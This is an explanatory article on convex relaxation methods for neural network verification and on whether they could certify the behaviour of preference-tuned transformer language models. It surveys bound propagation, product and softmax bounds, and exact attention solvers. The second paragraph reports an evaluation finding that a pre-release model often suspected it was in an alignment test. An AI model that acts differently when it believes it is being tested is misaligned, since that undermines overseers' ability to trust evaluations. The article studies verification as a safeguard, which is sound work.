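# Could convex relaxations certify the behavior of fine-tuned language models?

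## What convex relaxation proves and what preference tuning produces

Convex relaxation is a family of methods for proving that a neural network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a set. Most of the methods date from around 2018. Researchers built them for small image classifiers, where the condition is usually that no slight change to the pixels alters the label. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on far larger networks called language models. Developers finish these models with preference tuning, which trains them further toward responses that people prefer, or that a reward model used in place of people scores highly. Whether convex relaxation could prove anything useful about how such a model behaves is an open question.

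Tests alone do not settle how a model will behave, partly because a model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (also covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). A proof about a set of inputs holds for each of them, whether or not the model takes that input for a test.

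### The verification problem

A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each possible label and picks the label with the highest. Take an input x₀ to which the network gives the label y, and write f_y(x) for the logit of y on an input x. The logit margin over a rival label i is f_y(x) − f_i(x). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, pose the verification problem in essentially these terms: show that

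min f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0, over all x in S and all i ≠ y.

In the standard case, the input set S contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most some ε. S and the condition on the output together form the specification, and a proof that the condition holds throughout S is called a certificate. The certificate guarantees that the label stays constant on S, but the label could still be wrong.

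The minimum is hard to compute because networks stack nonlinear layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The most common such function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU can take either sign somewhere in S, the neuron is unstable, and an exact solver may have to treat the two signs as separate cases. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The general problem is NP-complete, and Salman and colleagues cite Reluplex, an early exact solver that could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons with five inputs and five outputs.

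A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Exact solvers are both, while convex relaxation trades completeness for speed.

Wong and Kolter (2017) give a short argument for soundness in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. The outputs that the network can produce from inputs in S form a set Z, which generally has dents and folds that make it difficult to search. Wong and Kolter enclose Z in a larger convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The margin is a linear function of the logits, and minimizing a linear function over a suitably described convex set is a tractable problem in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. Because the larger set contains Z, the minimum margin over it cannot be higher than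 the true minimum. If the minimum over the larger set is positive, the true margin is positive everywhere in S.

A negative value is inconclusive, because the point that produces it may lie inside the enclosure but outside Z, where no input leads. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their method, when used to detect manipulated images, catches all those within the stated perturbation size but also flags some harmless images. The gap is the distance between the certified bound and the true worst case. A bound with a large gap is loose, and one so loose that it rules nothing out is vacuous. Most of the dispute over applying these methods to language models is about the size of the gap.

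### Relaxing a network with two neurons

A tiny network shows where the gap comes from. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, compare relaxations on a network with two inputs and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose both inputs range between −1 and 1, and the specification requires the output to stay below 2.5. Splitting on the sign of each neuron's input gives four cases, in which the output equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these can exceed 2, so the specification holds. A relaxation succeeds if it proves this without enumerating the cases.

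Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method. It tracks a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron separately. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of the corresponding input and each negative weight by the lower limit; for the lower limit it does the reverse. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and the bound on the sum is 4. The sum can't reach 4, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. IBP misses this because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same x₂ as input.

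The triangle relaxation keeps some of it. Suppose that the input t to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of the ReLU over that range is a bent line, and the smallest convex set around it is a triangle, given by three inequalities on the output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear on the range and the relaxation is exact. Rüdiger Ehlers used the triangle in 2017 as a step inside an exact solver. Wong and Kolter based a fast method on it in a 2018 conference paper. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program, the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints. Solving one for every image and every rival label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, a companion optimization in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the original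 minimum. They show that the dual is a network much like the one used to compute gradients, and that a single backward pass through it yields a bound.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edge of the triangle is z ≤ t/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The x₂ terms have cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is still too weak to establish the specification.

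Linear bound propagation applies the same idea across many layers without a linear-program solver. Its best-known form is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN bounds each neuron's output with one line above and one below. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the triangle's upper edge. The triangle has two lower edges and a single line cannot follow both, so CROWN uses z ≥ αt, choosing a slope α between 0 and 1 for each neuron based on its l and u. Earlier methods such as Fast-Lin gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

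The algorithm then works backward from the output. It writes the quantity of interest as a linear function of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron by one of its two lines, taking the line that keeps the bound valid given the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the same step repeats until only the input remains. Salman and colleagues write out the end point. If the margin is at least a·x + b for every x in S, with a vector a and a number b that the algorithm has computed, and if each entry of x may move by ε, then the margin is at least

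a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

On the two-neuron network, linear bound propagation gives a bound of 3, the same as the triangle, because only the upper lines affect the result. In deeper networks it can be looser than the full linear program but never tighter. However, it is fast, and CROWN also covers smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid by enclosing each curve between two lines. This matters for language models, many of which use smooth functions in place of ReLU.

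In their semidefinite relaxation, Raghunathan and colleagues replace z = max(0, t) with the equivalent conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0. The last condition makes the problem nonconvex because it multiplies unknowns together, so they give every product of two unknowns its own variable and arrange these variables in a matrix. A matrix of genuine products has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Dropping the rank requirement but keeping the matrix positive semidefinite makes the problem convex.

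The geometry is easier to picture than the algebra. Every number in the network becomes a vector, and its value is the vector's component along a fixed unit vector e. In the example, x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most 1, and a ReLU whose input is the vector w can output at most (w·e + |w|)/2. The two neurons together therefore give at most

x₁·e + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

The largest value of this expression is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which occurs when x₁ points along e and x₂ is perpendicular to it, so the output stays below 2.5. For a single ReLU the triangle is at least as tight, so the whole advantage comes from treating the two neurons jointly.

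The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program can grow with network size. For one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, with random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. They also tested both on a four-layer network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's training had included manipulated images but no relaxation. With pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the linear program certified none of 1,000 test images. The semidefinite program left 18% uncertified, while an attack succeeded on 9%. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. That is already slow for a network of a few hundred neurons, which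 is about as favorable a case as possible.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues showed that a large class of algorithms cannot close the gap. The class includes any method that replaces each nonlinear function with a convex enclosure of its own graph, given lower and upper limits on its input. For a ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle. They also proved that, for the usual nonlinearities, the best bound from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem equals the best bound from this layer-by-layer relaxation. Interval propagation, Wong and Kolter's dual method and CROWN all belong to this class, so none of them can prove a bound below 3 on the two-neuron network.

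Salman and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. The tightest version of the relaxation requires solving two linear programs for every neuron in the network, so their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the result with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient to search for a damaging change to the image. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on attacked images), PGD's estimate of the smallest damaging change was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the best relaxation could certify as safe. The gap was smaller for networks whose training had targeted the relaxation itself.

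PGD may miss some damaging changes, which could explain part of such a gap, but a comparison with an exact solver suggests that this is not the main explanation. For one adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, at ε = 0.03, the solver placed the true error rate under attack between 4.2% and 5.8%. The best relaxation could prove only that the rate was at most 10.0%, and a faster, greedy version gave a bound of 13.4%. At ε = 0.1, the best relaxation's bound was 61.6%, while the solver, which ran out of time on some images, placed the true rate between 16.3% and 34.4%. Using more computation within the framework tightened the bound but still left a large gap.

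Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to several causes, and the two-neuron network illustrates one of them. The triangle for the first neuron uses only the fact that x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. It forgets that x₁ and x₂ are each at most 1. Relaxing the ReLU over the joint box of inputs, together with the sum that feeds it, brings that information back. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂, and since x₂ ≥ −1, the number 1 + x₂ is never negative. Hence

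ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂.

The same reasoning gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and leaves 2, which is the exact answer. Each neuron still has its own relaxation, and the bound improves because that relaxation is stated in terms of the original inputs instead of their sum.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents working verifiers based on this kind of inequality. One is a fast propagation method that surpassed the strongest possible algorithm in the earlier framework without modeling interactions among several neurons. So the barrier applies to only one way of relaxing a network, and other convex methods can surpass it.

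The joint relaxation is exact in the example partly because the box of inputs is exact. Deeper in a network, the box around a layer's values is itself loose, and each layer's bounds are used to compute the next layer's. Salman and colleagues point out that a loose bound early on makes all the later ones looser. Branch and bound can tighten the result by splitting an unstable neuron into its positive and negative cases and certifying each, but this requires more computation. If it splits every unstable neuron, it becomes an exact solver with exponential running time. Computing the tightest relaxation for an entire network is no easier than solving the verification problem itself.

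### What a language model computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. A table assigns each token a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and the network transforms these vectors layer by layer. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer architecture, whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, much like the classifiers above, applied to each position separately.

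An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores that position's query against the key at each position j that it may draw on, using

(qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the average of the values with those weights. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, describe the operation in this form and take its two rounds of multiplication, query by key and weight by value, as the main target of their work.

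After the last layer, the model outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts these logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit exceeds another's by a margin m is eᵐ times as likely. The system samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps to generate a response. The probability π(y|x) of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

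### What preference tuning adds

Initial training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Such a model can follow a question with more questions, or an insult with a worse one, because both patterns occur in text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good responses, and the resulting model often serves as the reference model π₀ for preference tuning.

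In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better. Call the better response y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), a network that outputs a single number, so that the probability of the annotators' choice is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model π to maximize

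E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

with prompts from a training collection and responses from π itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those prompts and responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and the positive number β sets its price. Without this term, training tends to drift toward odd text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. The objective has an exact solution in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, for instance, a response with 0.2 more reward than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in its odds against it. Actual training only approximates this solution. Even at the optimum, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability as long as its reward is finite, so tuning of this kind makes unwanted responses rarer without excluding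 them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. An annotator's choice depends on the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, by minimizing the average of

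−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

The quantity inside σ is a margin between two whole responses, measured relative to the reference model. DPO trains the model to increase this margin on the pairs in the training data. A certificate would require a margin to stay positive on every input in a set, including inputs unlike any in that data. A low average loss does not guarantee this. The KL term in RLHF is also an average, so it can be small even when the model changes a lot on rare prompts.

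Both procedures normally change the weights but not the architecture. A verifier needs only the finished weights, so the relaxations described above work no better or worse on a tuned network than on the same network before tuning.

### Where a language model differs from an image classifier

An attention head multiplies the query and the key, which both change with the input, and the early relaxations never had to handle such products. Huang and colleagues note that they do not arise in feed-forward networks. The weights in a feed-forward layer are constants, and linear bounds pass through multiplication by a constant without loss. A triangle around a function of one variable does not enclose a product of two variables, and verifiers for transformers need separate bounds for products and for softmax.

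Depth and size make every source of slack worse. The fully connected networks that Salman and colleagues tested had one or two hidden layers and at most 500 neurons, and the bounds were already loose. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights. Exact solvers cannot yet replace the relaxations because, as Huang and colleagues observe, they do not scale even to transformers the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by 2026 standards.

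Pixel values also vary almost continuously, and changing each by a hundredth leaves an image that looks the same to a person, whereas text changes one token at a time. The embeddings of two tokens are separated by a continuum of points that correspond to no text, so a certificate for a ball of embeddings may have to cover inputs that nobody can type. The same ball may leave out a paraphrase that any reader would treat as equivalent. Raghunathan and colleagues conceded in 2018 that meaning-preserving rewording lacked a well-defined mathematical model.

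A classifier gives its answer in one set of logits, while a language model's behavior spans many generated tokens. A positive margin at one step shows that one token is more likely than another, which is a weak guarantee under random sampling. With two candidates and a margin of 2, the less likely token still appears about 12% of the time, and reducing its probability below one in a million requires a margin of nearly 14. Each sampled token also becomes part of the input for the next step, so the set of inputs to cover grows with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, and no known formula identifies the harmful ones.

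## The case for extending convex relaxation to transformers

Several research groups think better bounds can solve the problem of relaxing attention. An attention head only multiplies, adds, exponentiates and divides, and most of the rest of a transformer layer is linear maps and functions of one variable, for which good bounds already existed. Given a sound linear bound for each operation, a method like CROWN can chain the bounds to certify the whole network. On this view, a loose certificate means that some of the bounds need tightening, and researchers have been tightening them one after another since 2020.

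### Why attention is harder to relax than ReLU

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. The verifier had to handle products of two varying quantities, the softmax's division by a varying total, and the dependence of each position's output on the input at every position. The softmax makes the positions especially interdependent, because raising one token's score lowers the weight on every other token.

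The dependence between positions mainly adds computation. CROWN's backward pass would need a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by expressing bounds as linear functions of the perturbed words alone and carrying them forward through the attention layers. They use the backward pass everywhere else. For a text of n tokens, this cuts the number of matrices by a factor of about n.

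The comparison used small sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. It measured the certified radius, which is the largest distance one word's embedding can move in any direction while the verifier still proves that the label stays the same. On Yelp reviews, a fully backward pass took 140 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.947. The combined method took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. Carrying bounds forward through every layer took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

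### Linear bounds on a product

The products affect how tight the bounds are. Suppose that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The same argument applied to (x − l_x)(u_y − y) gives an upper bound:

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

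Each bound is a plane over the rectangle of possible values of x and y. Shi and colleagues proved that no other bounding plane lies closer to xy on average over that rectangle. The formulas also take little compute to evaluate, which matters because a transformer performs many multiplications.

The planes can still be far off when x and y depend on each other. In the extreme case, they are the same variable, ranging from −1 to 1. The lower bound then becomes −x − y − 1, which equals −1 at zero, although x² is never negative. No other plane would do better there, because any plane that stays below xy on the whole square is at most −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its height at the center is the average of its heights at those corners. The square includes these corners even though they are impossible when x = y. A milder form of this loss of precision occurs whenever a token attends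 to itself, since the same vector produces both its query and its key.

For the softmax, Shi and colleagues bound each exponential above by a chord and below by a tangent line, then add these bounds. They treat the division as a reciprocal followed by a product and bound each step. They then use the same product bounds to multiply the attention weights by the values.

They tested the method on transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads, and hidden sizes of 256 for attention and 512 for the feed-forward part, using Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. They removed the variance terms from the networks' normalization step, which tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. The table gives average radii, in straight-line distance (the ℓ₂ norm), for ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens.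 The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label when substituted.

| Data | Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
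| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The radius that IBP certifies shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer, so its certificates are practically useless even for two layers. The linear bounds also shrink, but far more slowly. The true safe radius lies between the linear bound and the last column. It may be well below the last column, because a point between words could change the label at a smaller distance than any real word does. Shi and colleagues consider the gap between the linear bound and the last column comparable to earlier results for feed-forward networks, where the upper limits were roughly ten times the certified ones.

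They also found that the radii carry information about the model. SST includes sentiment ratings for individual words, so they compared each word's certified radius with its rating's distance from neutral. Across 100 sentences, the average distance was 0.57 for the words with the smallest radii and 0.01 for those with the largest. Rankings based on gradients barely separated the two groups, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40. This is good evidence that the one-layer bounds follow what the network does. However, Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they called "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

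### Keeping track of shared inputs

One response to the x = y problem is to record where each number came from. Zonotopes, a kind of convex set, do this by representing each quantity as a fixed center plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of such expressions that share symbols, called generators. For example, if x = 3 + e and y = 3 − e, their sum is exactly 6, but interval arithmetic would place it anywhere from 4 to 8.

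*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes in its survey of zonotope operations that addition is exact in this form but multiplication is not. A product of two expressions contains terms such as e₁e₂, which a verifier has to replace with a new symbol that covers their range. Zonotopes can still help with products. For example, if x and y both equal e, their product is e², and a verifier that uses the fact that squares are never negative recovers the correct lower bound of 0.

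In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to handle limits on the total change to an embedding as well as on the change to each coordinate. They derived sound rules for the dot product and the softmax, and reported average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the previous best method. They also certified long sentences in which any word could be replaced by a synonym, where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

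Huang and colleagues give a less favorable account, in which the zonotope method is much more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward propagation but certifies no more. The two accounts may refer to different baselines, because the older verifier has both a fast combined version and a slow, fully backward one. These versions gave nearly the same radii in the small test above, but their results could differ more in deeper networks. It is therefore safest to treat the factor of 28 as an improvement over a fast method at similar computational effort.

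### Relaxing the softmax as a whole

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed a different source of looseness. Earlier verifiers replaced the exponentials in softmax with straight lines and then did the same to the reciprocal, so the error from the first step fed into the second. In some of the paper's tests on synthetic data, the resulting upper bound was at least ten times farther from the true softmax than a constant would have been.

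Wei and colleagues instead keep the curves for as long as possible. The exponential and the reciprocal are both convex for positive values, so each can be its own lower bound, and only the upper bound has to be a straight line. Combining these gives a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on each softmax output. Verifiers such as CROWN require linear bounds, and a tangent plane to either curved bound is a sound one, so the curves are linearized only once. They also derived a second pair of bounds by rewriting the softmax using the log of the sum of exponentials. They proved that the first pair is always at least as tight as the older linear bounds, and that the second upper bound is at least as tight as the first. They proved the same for the second lower bound only when there are two inputs. With more inputs, either lower bound can be tighter.

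They then tested the bounds on three attention networks for MNIST digits, all adversarially trained, using 500 test images. At a pixel change of about 0.024, the share of images certified for the medium network rose from 11.0% with the old bounds to 46.0% with the best new ones. For the largest network, it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. The gains on text were much smaller. On a sentiment classifier with 74% accuracy, all the methods certified 63.2% of cases when each embedding coordinate could move by 0.04. At 0.16, the best new bound certified 28.2% and the old one 26.4%. The softmax was probably not the main source of looseness in that model.

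### Tuning the product bounds

Huang and colleagues returned to the products. Starting from the opposite corner of the rectangle gives another lower bound,

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y,

which lies just as close to xy on average as the first one. Any weighted average of the two planes is also sound and equally close on average. The same is true of the corresponding upper bounds. Huang and colleagues therefore leave the weights free and choose them by gradient descent, separately for each verification task, to make the final margin as high as possible. Average closeness is the wrong target, they argue, because a certificate depends on how tight the bounds are at the worst input.

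They also tried a convex quadratic lower bound. If ε_x and ε_y are half the widths of the ranges of x and y, the best plane lies ε_x·ε_y below xy on average, while their best quadratic lies two-thirds as far below. But bound propagation requires planes, and planes tangent to the quadratic usually did worse in their tests than the weighted averages.

The experiments used the same data and network sizes as those of Shi and colleagues, with 60 combinations of sentence and word position for Yelp and 50 for SST. The weighted averages improved the mean radius in every setting, but only by 0.3% to 10%. On three-layer Yelp models, for example, the mean ℓ₂ radius rose from 0.130 to about 0.142. One query on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed bounds. Huang and colleagues also measured the ranges that the verifier computed for attention products. The ranges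 were narrower with tuned bounds than with fixed ones, and the advantage grew with depth.

In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same family of planes by another route. Let p and q be the two lower bounds on xy. Since both are sound, so is the larger of them at each point, and

max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).

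This bound is tighter than either plane, but it is bent, and carrying every bend through the network would make the computation grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues therefore relax the new ReLU as CROWN would, replacing ReLU(t) with αt for some α between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes (1 − α)p + αq, the weighted average from Huang and colleagues' method. Introducing the ReLU is useful because techniques for choosing α in ordinary networks now apply to attention. Liu and colleagues adapted two of them, a quick rule that picks one of the planes and a slower search that adjusts every α to raise the margin.

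Their networks had one, two, three or six layers, with eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. They also included TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with four layers. They tested each of the ten models on 140 tasks, in which a single word's embedding could move within an ℓ₁ ball (which limits the total absolute change across its coordinates). With one layer, the new methods did about as well as Shi and colleagues' verifier or slightly better. With six, the quick rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and the search up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. The search was also slow, averaging 974 seconds on six-layer SST models, compared with 11 for Shi and colleagues' verifier and 13 for the quick rule.

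### Solving the softmax problem exactly

The methods so far all tighten a relaxation. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) showed that one part of the problem needs no relaxation, because a verifier can solve that part exactly in about the time it takes to sort a list.

Consider one query and K keys. An earlier pass of CROWN provides a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j for each score s_j, and these K intervals form the score box. The rest of the network contributes a coefficient c_j for each key, which is a lower limit on what that key's value would add to the margin if it received all the attention. Using lower limits is sound because attention weights are never negative. The verifier now needs the lowest possible weighted average of the coefficients. Writing y_j for the exponential of s_j, this means minimizing

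F = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K),

where each y_j lies between L_j = exp(l_j) and U_j = exp(u_j). Earlier verifiers relaxed the softmax first and brought in the coefficients afterward. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use the coefficients from the start.

The minimum always occurs at a corner of the box, where every score is at one of its two limits. To see why, hold all the y's fixed except y_i. Let A be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and D the sum of the other terms in the denominator. Then

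F = (c_i·y_i + A) / (y_i + D),

and its derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_i·D − A) / (y_i + D)².

The denominator is positive and the numerator does not contain y_i, so F either rises, falls, or stays constant across the whole interval for y_i. We can therefore move y_i to one of its limits without increasing F. Starting from any minimum and doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner with the same value. Mathematicians have known this property of ratios since the 1960s.

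It does not yet give a practical method, because a box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, or more than 10³⁸ for 128 keys. The new result is that only K + 1 of them can matter. Let ρ be the minimum of F. Since F is at least ρ everywhere in the box, the sum

(c₁ − ρ)y₁ + … + (c_K − ρ)y_K

is never negative, and it equals zero where F reaches its minimum. So the point that minimizes F also minimizes this sum, and each term of the sum involves only one score. If c_j is below ρ, the term is smallest when y_j is as large as possible. If c_j is above ρ, it is smallest when y_j is as small as possible. Once the keys are in order of their coefficients, the best corner must have the first m scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. The algorithm does not know ρ in advance, so it tries every m from 0 to K.

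In full, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the keys by coefficient, from lowest to highest.
2. Subtract the largest upper limit from all the limits and exponentiate them. The subtraction prevents numerical overflow and leaves the ratio unchanged.
3. Compute running totals of U_j and c_j·U_j from the start of the list, and of L_j and c_j·L_j from the end.
4. For each m, add the matching totals and divide to obtain F at that corner.
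5. Return the smallest of the K + 1 results.

Sorting takes the most time, so the cost grows in proportion to K log K.

Suppose there are three keys, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the coefficients are −1, 0 and 2. Each y_j then lies between 1 and e (about 2.718), and only four of the eight corners need checking.

| Scores at their upper limit | F | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1 + 0 + 2) / 3 | 0.333 |
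| First | (−e + 0 + 2) / (e + 2) | −0.152 |
| First and second | (−e + 0 + 2) / (2e + 1) | −0.112 |
| All | (−e + 0 + 2e) / 3e | 0.333 |

The minimum is about −0.152. A cruder verifier might bound each attention weight separately. The first weight is at most 0.576 and the third is at least 0.155, which gives a bound of −0.576 + 2 × 0.155, or about −0.265. No set of scores produces both extremes, because the first weight is highest when the second score is 0 and the third is lowest when the second score is 1. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is about learned controllers, reduces the same loss of precision differently, by expressing all the softmax outputs in shared symbols so that their differences stay accurate.

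The algorithm finds the true minimum over the box, so no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score limits can return a better bound. A tighter bound requires information that the box leaves out. For example, two scores may depend on the same pixels in a way that prevents both from reaching their limits at once.

### How much the exact solution certifies

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the algorithm into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which uses CROWN to find the score limits and then solves each attention row exactly. They tested it on small image classifiers with a single attention layer, which divide an MNIST digit into square patches and treat each patch as a token. There were two tasks, a binary one of telling 0 from 1 and one of recognizing all ten digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified. The radius is the largest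 change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Tokens | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The large improvement on the binary task came from changing only how the verifier handles attention. At radius 0.03 with 16 tokens, most of the images that CROWN could not certify were safe. The ten-digit results are much weaker. A certificate there must rule out nine other labels instead of one, and the network was less accurate, at 87.5% compared with 99.2%. Some of the uncertified images may be vulnerable, but the results do not show how many.

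In a test on synthetic attention problems at radius 0.02, the exact method certified 18.0% of 600 random trials with four keys, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more, up to the maximum of 128. The bounds deteriorated much less than these rates suggest. The average gap between the certified margin and the lowest margin an attack could find grew only from 0.456 with four keys to 0.543 with 128. Over the same range, the lowest margin the attack found fell from about 0.25 to about 0.01, so the larger problems left almost nothing to certify. The test also used crude interval products to compute the score limits. It is therefore weak evidence that the method fails on long inputs, but it offers no evidence that the method can handle the thousands of tokens that language models routinely attend to.

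The exact method also compares well with methods that use more computation. On one set of 24 small attention problems, it certified 50.0%, taking about 0.04 seconds per problem. A version of CROWN that tunes its slopes for each problem certified 25.0%, and branch and bound certified 29.2% with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The tuned version of CROWN did better on a block with several heads and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. There it certified 41.0% at radius 0.03, while Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%.

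An attention layer followed by a feed-forward network is closer to a real transformer block. For this setup, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran both verifiers and kept the higher bound for each rival label, which is sound because each bound is valid on its own. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the network classified 70.8% of images correctly. At radius 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images and the combined method certified 14.0%. In a similar block for MNIST digits, the combined method took about 1.1 seconds per image, roughly ten times as long as CROWN. The exact softmax step took about 0.02% of that time, and computing the limits on its inputs took nearly all the rest.

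### The inference to larger models

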